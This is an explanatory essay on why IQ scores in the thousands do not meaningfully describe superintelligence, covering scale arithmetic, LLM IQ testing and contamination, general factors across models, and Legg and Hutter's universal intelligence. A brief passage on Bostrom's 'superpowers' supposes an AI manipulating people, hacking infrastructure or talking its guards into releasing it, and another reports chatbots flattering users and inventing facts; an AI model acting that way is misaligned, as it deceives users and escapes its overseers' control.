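People who give a superintelligence an IQ of 1,600 often add that it would be ten times as smart as Einstein or 16 times as smart as the average person. Both comparisons require a scale with a true zero, which IQ lacks. The multiple also depends on the scale the test's publisher chose. Most IQ tests now have a standard deviation of 15, but older editions of the Stanford-Binet used 16 and the Cattell tests use 24. Individual Wechsler subtests have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.

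| Scale | Average score | Score 100 standard deviations higher | Apparent multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most current IQ tests | 100 | 1,600 | 16 |
| Older Stanford-Binet | 100 | 1,700 | 17 |
| Cattell | 100 | 2,500 | 25 |
| Wechsler subtests | 10 | 310 | 31 |

All four rows describe the same position relative to other people. A machine can't be both 16 and 31 times as smart as the average person, and there is no reason to prefer one of these multiples to the others.

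Height shows why twice the IQ doesn't mean twice the intelligence. Suppose doctors reported men's heights as a "height quotient", with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, a man with a height quotient of 200 is about 222 centimetres tall, which is only 27% above average. A quotient of 1,600 corresponds to 8.75 metres, which is five times the average height, not 16 times. A man with a quotient of zero is still 128 centimetres tall. A tape measure gives the right multiple for height, but psychologists have no equivalent instrument for intelligence.

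In *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?*, a discussion on a forecasting site, one participant calls doubling an IQ "dimensionally invalid" because an IQ is basically another way to write a percentile. The person who proposed the question replies that IQ belongs in the discussion because people judge AI by human standards. That is a fair reason to compare AI with people, but Google DeepMind's definition of ASI does so without IQ.

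The multiples are often inconsistent, too. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported that Son expected computers to have an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average human", but an IQ of 10,000 is only 100 times the average of 100. Urban's two figures are even further apart. By this arithmetic, someone 170,000 times more intelligent than the average person would have an IQ of about 17 million, whereas 12,952 is only about 130 times the average. Errors of this size are easy to miss because readers would expect the same things from the machine either way.

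They matter more when a writer uses the multiple as a premise. Urban argues that if human brains could invent wifi, then something "100 or 1,000 or 1 billion times smarter" should have no trouble controlling the position of every atom in the world. He draws the same conclusion from 100 as from a billion, so the size of the multiple makes no difference to his argument. Whether any machine could do this depends on energy, precision and the laws of physics, and Urban's multiples provide no information about those.

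#### The old quotient

Scores this high don't have a useful meaning as ratio IQs, which are mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100. A ten-year-old would need a mental age of 160 for an IQ of 1,600, 1,000 for an IQ of 10,000, and 100,000 for an IQ of one million. A mental age of 160 means doing as well on the test as the average 160-year-old, but no 160-year-olds exist. Lewis Terman also noticed that average scores stop rising in the mid-teens, so even a mental age of 40 doesn't represent greater ability than one of 16.

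The formula gives such scores a definite meaning only for very young test takers. A one-year-old who performed like an average sixteen-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 16 ÷ 1 × 100 = 1,600. If a machine's age were counted from when it was switched on, a machine that performed like an average sixteen-year-old would have an IQ of one million at 14 hours old and 10,000 at about two months. Its IQ would keep falling as it got older, even if its abilities never changed. A ratio IQ measures how early an ability appears, which is not what Son or Gawdat wanted to describe.

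### Giving the number a new meaning

Someone who wants to keep the large numbers could redefine them to measure something that, unlike IQ, has a true zero, most plausibly computing power, speed or output. An average person would score 100, and a machine with twice as much would score 200. A score of 1,600 would then mean sixteen times as much as an average person, though not necessarily sixteen times as much intelligence.

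#### Computing power

IBTimes UK reports that another analyst, Marko Vidrih, described Staikos's figure of 1,600 for GPT-5 as a measure of raw processing power, not of human-like genius. But Gawdat had reached the same number by multiplying Einstein's supposed IQ by ten, without measuring any processing power. Vidrih's interpretation would require a new calculation, starting with an estimate of the brain's processing power.

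Urban gives one from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who put the brain at 10 quadrillion calculations a second, or 10¹⁶. If that counts as 100, then:

Compute score = 100 × calculations per second ÷ 10¹⁶

A score of 10,000 requires 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed that speed in 2022. Scientists use it for work such as simulating stars, materials and the climate, and nobody considers it a superintelligence. A score of one million requires 10²⁰ calculations a second. Current AI processors each perform roughly 10¹⁵ or more at low precision, so the 100,000 that Nvidia's chief executive said had trained GPT-6 Astra would together score about one million. GPT-6 Astra still did worse than professionals on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

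This score measures something real that engineers can check, and computing power has been important to progress in AI. But it describes the hardware whatever program is running, so the same computer would score one million whether it was training Astra or playing noughts and crosses. The score also depends on a very uncertain figure for the brain. If the brain actually does 10¹⁷ calculations a second, every machine's score falls by a factor of ten.

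#### Speed

A speed score is closer to what people mean by intelligence because it compares how long a person and a machine take to do the same thinking. Urban says neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors run at 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times as fast. If an average person scores 100, a machine would score one billion by this measure.

Yudkowsky and Soares's more cautious estimate of 10,000 times human speed would give an IQ of one million. The figure would then have a clear meaning, and probably the best one anyone could give it.

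A speed score would still measure how fast a machine works, not how well. A machine with a speed score of one million and a poor investor's judgement would make poor investments more quickly. Speed also varies by task, since thinking faster barely shortens a drug trial. A single speed score would therefore require everyone to agree on which tasks to include and how to weight them.

The comparison doesn't work for tasks that the average person can't do in any amount of time, which are the tasks people most want a superintelligence to do. If a person would never find a certain proof, dividing the person's time by the machine's gives infinity, whether the machine needed a minute or a decade.

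#### Output

An output score would measure how much useful work a machine does. If a translation system produced as much text of acceptable quality in a day as 16 average translators, it would score 1,600 for translation. Employers would find this score useful, and it would remain meaningful even in the millions.

However, the score would depend on how many copies of the system its owner could afford to run. Two copies would do the work of 32 translators and score 3,200, but neither would translate better than the original. By the same measure, a translation agency with 100 average employees would have an IQ of 10,000, which is Son's figure, even though its translations would be no better than those of a single employee.

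Output also has no common unit. A company can count translated pages or parcels delivered, but adding them to scientific discoveries requires a price for each, and the total depends on those prices. Some of the most valuable work, such as proving a theorem, needs to be done only once, and repeating it adds very little value. Sixteen average mathematicians are unlikely to equal one very good one on such a problem, so a machine's score of 1,600 for routine calculations would give little idea of its chances of solving it.

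A large number could be based on a machine's computing power, speed or output, but the same machine could score a million on one of these and 100 on another. Calling the score an IQ would hide which one was measured. It would be clearer to say that a system reads 10,000 times as fast as a person or does the work of 16 translators.

### An IQ of 6,455

Bostrom's objection would apply even if psychologists solved all the problems of scale. In his 2014 book he imagines learning for certain that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, and asks, "then what?" People care about IQ because it is related to other things. Someone with an IQ of 130 is more likely than someone with 90 to do well at school and in many demanding jobs. Researchers know this because they have tested many people with such scores and followed what they did, but they have nobody with a score of 6,455 to study.

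Estimates of the correlation between general ability and job performance in humans range from .16 to .51. If the relationship were linear at every level, an IQ 424 standard deviations above the mean would predict job performance between 68 and 216 standard deviations above a typical colleague's. It is hard to imagine what that would mean for a bus driver, who can at best arrive on time with every passenger unharmed. Even for a research scientist, nothing in the data suggests that the relationship stays linear beyond the range of the people studied.

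Bostrom also points out that the AI might have less general intelligence than a normal adult. It could consist of special-purpose programs that solve typical test questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else. A short test is informative about people because of the general factor, but a machine's abilities needn't be correlated in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that an excellent result on an IQ test doesn't justify assuming that a present-day system has broad abilities outside that kind of task. Likewise, a few foolish errors don't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

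Bostrom thinks tests designed for both machines and people could be useful for science and AI development. But they would not fully answer his objection, because researchers could not tell from a superhuman score what a system could achieve in the world unless they knew how scores in that range related to results.

Bostrom therefore proposes asking whether a system has specific abilities that would give it power. He lists six: improving its own intelligence, planning to reach distant goals, manipulating people, breaking into computer systems, developing new technology, and doing economically valuable work. A system that is good enough at one of them has what he calls a "superpower". Hacking, for example, could let it steal money or take control of infrastructure, and skill at persuasion might let a confined system talk its guards into releasing it.

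This list is more useful than an IQ for preparing for a powerful AI. If a system is good at hacking, its owners should keep it away from networks it could damage. If it is good at manipulation, they should worry about the people who talk to it. Bostrom expects a full superintelligence to have all six superpowers, but he allows that a less complete system might have only some. For instance, a large collective of human-like minds could be enormously productive and still be poor at strategy, a weakness that a single score, however high, would not reveal.

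## What IQ tests show about existing AI systems

People regularly give IQ tests to the language models behind chatbots. In July 2026 the best of these models scored 136 on a set of unpublished questions, a score that about one person in 120 reaches. The score shows how well the model solved those puzzles, but it is harder to know what else to infer from it, because psychologists developed IQ tests for people and checked them only on people.

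### The Tracking AI scores

The best-known scores come from Tracking AI, a website on which the journalist Maxim Lott quizzes AI models every day. He uses one public test and one secret test. The public test is Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual puzzles and a 25-minute time limit. In the sample puzzle, the test taker completes the pattern in a grid of nine boxes by choosing one of six shapes for the empty box. Scores run from 85 to 145, so each additional correct answer adds about two IQ points on average. Mensa International's *Mensa IQ Challenge* offers the same puzzles "for entertainment purposes only", and a high score doesn't qualify anyone for membership.

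Lott wrote the secret test, usually called the offline test, after OpenAI's o1 model answered 25 of the 35 public questions correctly in 2024. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, he wanted to know whether those questions were in o1's training data. o1 still outscored other models on the new questions.

Models that can't process images get a written description of each puzzle. This makes the puzzles easier in one way, because the writer has already picked out the features that matter. In Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), a ranking based on the public test, the top ten were all text-only models. The gap between these models and those that see the images has since shrunk. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.4 Pro that works from the pictures shared first place in April 2026.

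A language model may also answer the same question differently on different days. Lott therefore repeats each test and publishes a rolling average. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that the average covers seven runs. In a study PsyPost describes, researchers instead turned down a setting called temperature so that each model always gave its most likely answer.

ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports the July 2026 results. Several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline test, Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable scored 130, and the next models scored between about 117 and 123. No model had previously scored above 130 on that test. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra.

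A model's IQ score depends heavily on who does the testing. In spring 2026, Pulse reported a public-test score of 145 for GPT-5.4 Pro. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150, but doesn't explain how a model could exceed the test's stated maximum of 145. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) reports that a separate site, AI IQ, put the standard GPT-5.4 at about 131. On the offline test, every model still scored 130 or below.

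### Questions seen in training

Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where people discuss the answers to public tests. A model trained on those discussions may reproduce an answer without working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. This can inflate the model's score, just as studying the answer key would inflate a person's.

The gap between Lott's two tests suggests that contamination is a real problem. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored 136 on the public test and only 116 on the offline one. About one person in seven scores 116 or higher, so the 20 points make the difference between a fairly bright person and a very unusual one. By September 2025 the best scores were about 140 and 125, according to Jaš and Gams (2025), in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*. They noticed another clue as well. Older models held up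 well against newer ones on the public test, whereas on the offline test nearly all the leaders were recent. That is what one would expect if the older models had learned some of the public answers. (Their paper needs some caution, since several of its references look like placeholders.)

The gap measures contamination only if the two tests are equally hard, and reports disagree about that. SupportPlan's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* says the offline test was designed to be as hard as Mensa Norway's, while CryptoSlate calls it harder. A few hundred people could settle the question by taking both tests. If their average scores were the same, a difference in difficulty could not explain why o3 scored 20 points lower on the offline test. But outsiders can't check how Lott converts the answers to IQs, because the questions are kept secret to keep them out of training data.

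Even unpublished questions can be familiar in form, because puzzles with grids and missing shapes have been in use for decades and a model may have trained on thousands of them. Researchers can test how much this helps by altering the task slightly. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models often failed to carry their reasoning over to modified versions of tasks they had handled well. The models in those studies were much weaker than today's, so the review can't show how GPT-5.6 would perform.

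### A clinical test, part by part

Psychologists avoid basing an IQ on a single type of puzzle when they can, so some researchers have given models most of a clinical test, the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult scale (2008). *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) describes how they converted each question to a prompt, in words for the verbal and memory subtests and with images for the visual ones.

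*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models from 2023 and 2024. Trained clinical psychologists scored the answers by the usual rules. The researchers left out subtests that require hands, such as arranging blocks, so the models have no score for processing speed. In the selected results, the first three rows are on the IQ scale and the others are subtest scores, with a mean of 10 and a maximum of 19.

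| Part of the test | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 141 | 141 | 145 |
| Working memory | 150 | 145 | 145 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 58 | 50 | 81 |
| Vocabulary | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Digit Span (repeat a string of digits) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Matrix Reasoning (complete a visual pattern) | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Figure Weights (balance a pair of scales) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
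| Picture Completion (find the missing part) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4o's scores for working memory and perceptual reasoning differ by 92 points, or more than six standard deviations. Clinicians sometimes see people whose verbal and visual scores differ by 30 or 40 points. The average of GPT-4o's three main scores is 116, which would suggest a fairly bright person with no particular weakness, but it doesn't describe any of GPT-4o's abilities.

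These models are now old, and their weakness at Matrix Reasoning has not lasted. The Mensa Norway test uses the same kind of puzzle, and later models working from pictures reached the top of its scale. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tracked the change by giving six Gemini models harder tests that they had designed themselves. One test asks which shapes would balance a pair of scales, and has versions in words and in pictures with the same underlying mathematics. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of the problems in words and 28% in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of both. Scores for finding what is missing from a picture improved more slowly, from 53% for the weakest model to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

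Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the uneven profile comes from a basic limitation in how the models are built, which more data and computing power may not remove. Their latest scores are evidence against this for the balance problems, because the gap between words and pictures closed completely. Their explanation fits missing parts better, but scores there still rose by 27 percentage points.

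### What digit span measures

All six models got the maximum score of 19 for Digit Span. In this subtest, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it, sometimes backwards or in ascending order. The strings get longer until the person fails, and the longest has only nine digits. Most adults can repeat about seven digits forwards. The subtest is useful because it strains working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and people with a longer span also tend to do somewhat better at reasoning.

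When a language model is asked to repeat nine digits, they remain available in its prompt while it answers, so the task is closer to copying from a sheet of paper than to remembering. A text editor can store and reproduce a million digits without an error, but this isn't evidence of an outstanding working memory.

Psychologists have a name for the condition that fails here. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. In symbols, for every question:

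P(answer | ability, group) = P(answer | ability)

The left side is the chance of a particular answer, given the test taker's ability and group. The equation means that once the ability is known, the group makes no further difference to that chance. Suppose a person and a text editor are equally poor at holding ideas in mind while reasoning. If Digit Span were invariant, they would have the same chance of repeating nine digits. But the person would nearly always fail and the editor would always succeed, so a score of 19 doesn't mean the same thing for both.

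Making the strings longer doesn't solve the problem, but it does show that a model can make mistakes even with the digits in its input. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used strings of up to 1,600 digits and asked models to pick out the identical string from four options. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 12 of the 18 questions right, and later models got all 18. A patient person with a printed copy could also get full marks by checking digit by digit, because the task has become proofreading.

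Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse on the balance problems when they were presented as pictures, although the mathematics was the same. For that model, the visual version partly tested the ability to interpret images, so a psychologist who saw only that score might conclude that the model was bad at algebra.

These failures of invariance are the best reason to distrust an IQ score for a machine. The psychologist Russell Warne, who works for a company that sells IQ tests, goes further and thinks such a score has "no scientific basis", since IQ depends on human cognitive processes. That seems hasty, because examiners mark only the answers. Jaš and Gams reasonably reply that a machine's behaviour on reasoning problems can be informative even if it thinks in an unfamiliar way. Solving new matrix puzzles does show that a model can solve puzzles of that kind.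 The problem Bostrom pointed out arises when somebody uses the score to predict how well the model will do at other things.

### A short program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe, 2003) describes a program of fewer than a thousand lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests. It recognised common types of question, such as number series, and applied a ready-made method to each. It could not hold a conversation, plan a journey or learn a new game, all of which a person with the same score could do. So although the score accurately counted right answers, it was a badly misleading guide to the program's other abilities.

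In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012), Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo responded to the psychologist Douglas Detterman, who had proposed using IQ tests to judge IBM's Watson, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They argued that IQ tests take a great deal for granted about the test taker. An examiner can assume that an adult who solves number series also understands speech and can find the way home, but can't safely assume this of a machine. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted tests that would work for any kind of system, with the difficulty of each question defined mathematically instead of by how many people get it wrong.

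Unlike the 2003 program, today's language models can converse, write software and explain jokes in addition to completing number series. If models that do well at one of these tasks also tend to do well at the others, part of Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection loses its force, because success at one would be some evidence of ability at the rest.

### A general factor across models

Researchers have found a general factor in the scores of AI models, as psychologists have in people's. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. One factor explained 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The figure for people is typically 40% to 60%, according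 to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

Newer work has found factors at least as strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) extends the method to creative tasks such as storytelling. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance, though two smaller factors also explained more than would be expected by chance.

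| Work | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

In *AGC-Bench*, the general factor accounts for 81.5% of the variance. Each of the six domains contributes one unit of variance after standardisation, and the factor accounts for 4.89 of the six units (4.89 ÷ 6 = 81.5%). *AGC-Bench* repeated the analysis 500 times with random sets of 60 models, and the factor hardly changed. It was also just as strong without the storytelling tasks.

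Krakauer concludes that, in strictly psychometric terms, AI models exhibit general intelligence. But a general factor is a pattern in the scores that several causes could produce, including model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an earlier analysis in which the main factor, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Squaring the correlation gives 0.49, so size could account for about half of the variance in that factor.

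Shared progress over time is another possible cause. If a psychologist tested children aged five to fifteen together without adjusting for age, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because the older children would be better at all three. Krakauer points out that samples of models have the same flaw, since early models do badly on every benchmark and late ones do well. The models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac themselves suggested that their factor might reflect achievement, as in what a student has learned, more than intelligence.

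If progress over time fully explained the factor, the factor should weaken when researchers compare only models from the same period. Krakauer tested this with four benchmarks. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one factor explained 92% of the variance, which is evidence against that explanation. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, it explained 64%. Krakauer links the fall to new models that specialise in long chains of reasoning, but four models are far too few to establish that link. With only four models, the first factor would explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were.

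A general factor can also exist alongside very uneven abilities. Suppose three models score 90, 92 and 94 on a verbal test and 10, 12 and 14 on a visual one. The scores correlate perfectly, because a model that scores two points higher on one test also scores two points higher on the other, yet all three models are far worse with pictures than with words. The factor can help rank models against one another, but placing them on a human scale would require tests that measure the same thing in people and machines. Correlations among models are not evidence that the tests do this.

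### Two extrapolations

Some writers have estimated IQs far above the Tracking AI results. In *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* (2021, updated until 2025), Alan Thompson, a former chair of a Mensa International group for gifted families, gives the leading models of 2025 an IQ equivalent of 195 or more. A score of 195 would match the highest one would expect among everyone alive. Tracking AI's best offline score at about the same time was 70 points lower, at 125.

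Thompson lists five reservations about his own estimate, and one is enough to invalidate it. He considers IQ scales unreliable above about 155, even with extended Wechsler norms, and the top 40 points of his estimate are above that. His *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* relates IQ to benchmarks that include difficult science questions. Models can do extremely well on these partly because they know more subjects than any one person, and IQ tests hardly measure that breadth. These benchmarks also have ceilings. In June 2026 Anthropic described one of them, GPQA Diamond, as saturated and planned to stop reporting it.

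Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a more modest claim in early 2025. He said it felt to him as if AI gained about one standard deviation of IQ, or 15 points, a year, but stressed that this was an impression and not science. His estimate roughly matched later results on the offline test, where the best score rose from o3's 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026, or 16 points a year. The rate was much higher over an earlier period. Jaš and Gams show the top offline score climbing from about 70 to 125 between May 2024 and September 2025, or about 41 points a year.

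Jaš and Gams extended these trends in straight lines and expected the best models to reach 140 on the offline test by June 2026, which was slightly too high. They projected 170 on the public test by September 2026, but Mensa Norway's scale stops at 145.

At a gain of 15 points a year, a model that started at 136 would also reach 195, the limit for any comparison with living people, in about four years. If somebody kept adding 15 points a year past that limit, the model would need almost a century to reach Gawdat's 1,600 and nearly 660 years to reach the 10,000 that Son expected within 30.

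## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Adding 15 IQ points a year to a machine's score until it reaches 10,000 makes sense only if all minds can be measured on a single scale, and AI researchers disagree about whether they can. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

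Anyone who says a superintelligence would be "far above" people has taken a side in this dispute, because they are assuming that minds can be ranked by intelligence.

### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against what they call the linear model, which holds that all intelligent beings can be placed, at least roughly, in a single ranking. "Linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. Someone who predicts an exponential intelligence explosion still relies on the linear model, because a graph of the explosion has to show intelligence as a single quantity on its vertical axis.

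Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Their first premise is that there are a great many possible goals and environments, and that no finite being could succeed in all of them. People get by on the Earth's surface, but almost any human plan would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space.

They add that no weighting of these goals and environments is uniquely correct. Suppose a researcher sorts tasks into types, gives each type a weight and combines a system's results into one number. "Model X" might put the system's intelligence at 3.56, but an about equally plausible "Model Y" would always give a very different answer. GPT-5's AGI score is a real example, ranging from 24% to 57% depending on how one averages the same ten results.

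If all abilities rose together, the weights would hardly matter, because a mind ahead at one task would be ahead at the others. The third premise is that abilities need not rise together outside humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that they do even in people, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thinks people have several separate intelligences. That doubt is the weakest part of their case, because people's scores on different mental tests do correlate. But a correlation found in humans may not hold in another species or in a machine. A general factor across AI models doesn't settle the matter either, because models can share that factor and still all be much worse with pictures than with words.

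The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, had made a similar case with animals. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which hardly any person could do, yet people easily outdo squirrels at most other mental tasks. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

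#### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, applies this way of thinking to chatbots. She calls them "savant systems", meaning AI systems that far exceed people in some respects and have serious deficits in others. The chatbots she describes, which were released before 2025, could write a ten-page paper in seconds, but they also invented facts, flattered their users and sometimes behaved erratically. Schneider uses "hyperintelligent AI" to cover both savant systems and superintelligences.

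Schneider contrasts both with "strict AGI", a system whose abilities match those of a normal human. Developers could turn a savant system into a strict AGI only by weakening its best abilities, which they have no reason to do. She therefore thinks a savant system could become superintelligent without ever resembling a person, and people who waited for a human-like machine as a warning would miss the change.

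Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this uneven kind of mind "strange intelligence". The strangeness is relative to people, and it can show up within a single skill. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, and an otherwise reliable image-recognition program will mislabel it. Later experiments found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. A mistake as silly as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle therefore doesn't prove that a program is far below human level, though it might seem to if intelligence were a single quantity. People also make ridiculous mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

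### Lorries and lamp posts

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodied arguments of this type a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. The paper, dated 1 April, "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". On this argument, any future machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others.

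The joke works because a lorry is obviously larger than a person, even though nobody has settled on a measure of size. So Kelly needs a further argument to get from "intelligence has many dimensions" to "smarter than humans is meaningless".

But the parody doesn't show that intelligence is like size in the relevant way. A lorry is taller, wider, longer and heavier than a person, so it is larger by every reasonable measure. Garfinkel and colleagues mention in a footnote that lamp posts also exceed human size, though only "in narrow dimensions". Whether a lamp post is larger than a person depends on how much height counts compared with width. The savant systems that Schneider describes are more like lamp posts, and the parody doesn't show whether their successors will exceed humans in every dimension.

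### Universal intelligence

The most developed defence of a single scale starts from almost the same definition that Chilson and Schwitzgebel use. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Unlike Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they think there is a principled way to weight the environments. Their formula is:

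Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. A person pressing keys also counts. The environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player wins two tossed coins by correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

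V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments in which the total can't exceed 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, even if they involve chance. It includes chess and, as far as anyone knows, the physical world.

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because there is usually no shorter way to produce them than to list them. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

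Some environments have to count for more than others, because E is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth, which an examiner would mark wrong.

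This weighting gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could earn a high reward in only one environment. If chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. A crude program that records which action has earned a reward after each observation would get a higher universal score, because it would earn some reward in a vast number of simple environments. Legg and Hutter say they don't know where people would rank, but suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

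#### The highest possible score

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, considers every possible future, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No agent can score higher, because AIXI maximises the same average that defines the score.

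But AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to a $10 note in each round and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the 13th round any sensible player will say yes, but this time the questioner shoots those who do. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI would still do better on average across all the worlds that fit the first twelve rounds.

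Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the end point of their continuum of intelligence, beyond both AGI and ASI. The universal score can't go above 1, which makes it very different from an IQ in the thousands. If an average person scored 0.01, no machine could score even 100 times as much. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) mentions a convention that gives an agent acting at random a score of ½. Under that convention, even the most intelligent agent possible scores less than twice as much as the random one. The scale has a lower and an upper limit, but twice the score doesn't mean anything like twice as capable.

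### Who chooses the weights

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate an exact universal score. Legg and Hutter accept this but say they offered a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely even though no set of tests can prove that a sequence is random. A practical test could generate environments at random and average an agent's results. Programs can also approximate AIXI, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need computing power that grows very rapidly for steady gains in intelligence.

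Intelligence could still be a single quantity even if nobody could calculate it. A more serious problem is that the formula depends on a "reference machine", in effect the programming language used to write the shortest programs. A program that is short in one language may be long in another. The difference is at most the length of a translator between the two languages, and mathematicians can ignore it for many purposes. But the universal score puts program length in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

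Leike and Hutter showed how seriously the choice of reference machine can undermine the theory, which Hutter had helped to create. Their example uses an AIXI built for one reference machine. In the example's environment, that AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever again, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. Some other reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, the AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a similar construction, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

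They also call the machines in these proofs unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and that may well be true. But nobody has found a definition of "natural" that picks out one machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define it by how easily the machines can simulate one another, and found that the method has no solution. Another approach is to require a machine that is easy to simulate on some standard computer, but then somebody has to choose the standard computer. Using the formula still means choosing a machine, even though it avoids choosing among tasks, so it doesn't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that every weighting is a choice.

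Some critics also reject the reason for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor may be a good guide to which explanation is true, but it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters more. For example, curing a disease is no less of an achievement just because describing the human body takes a long program.

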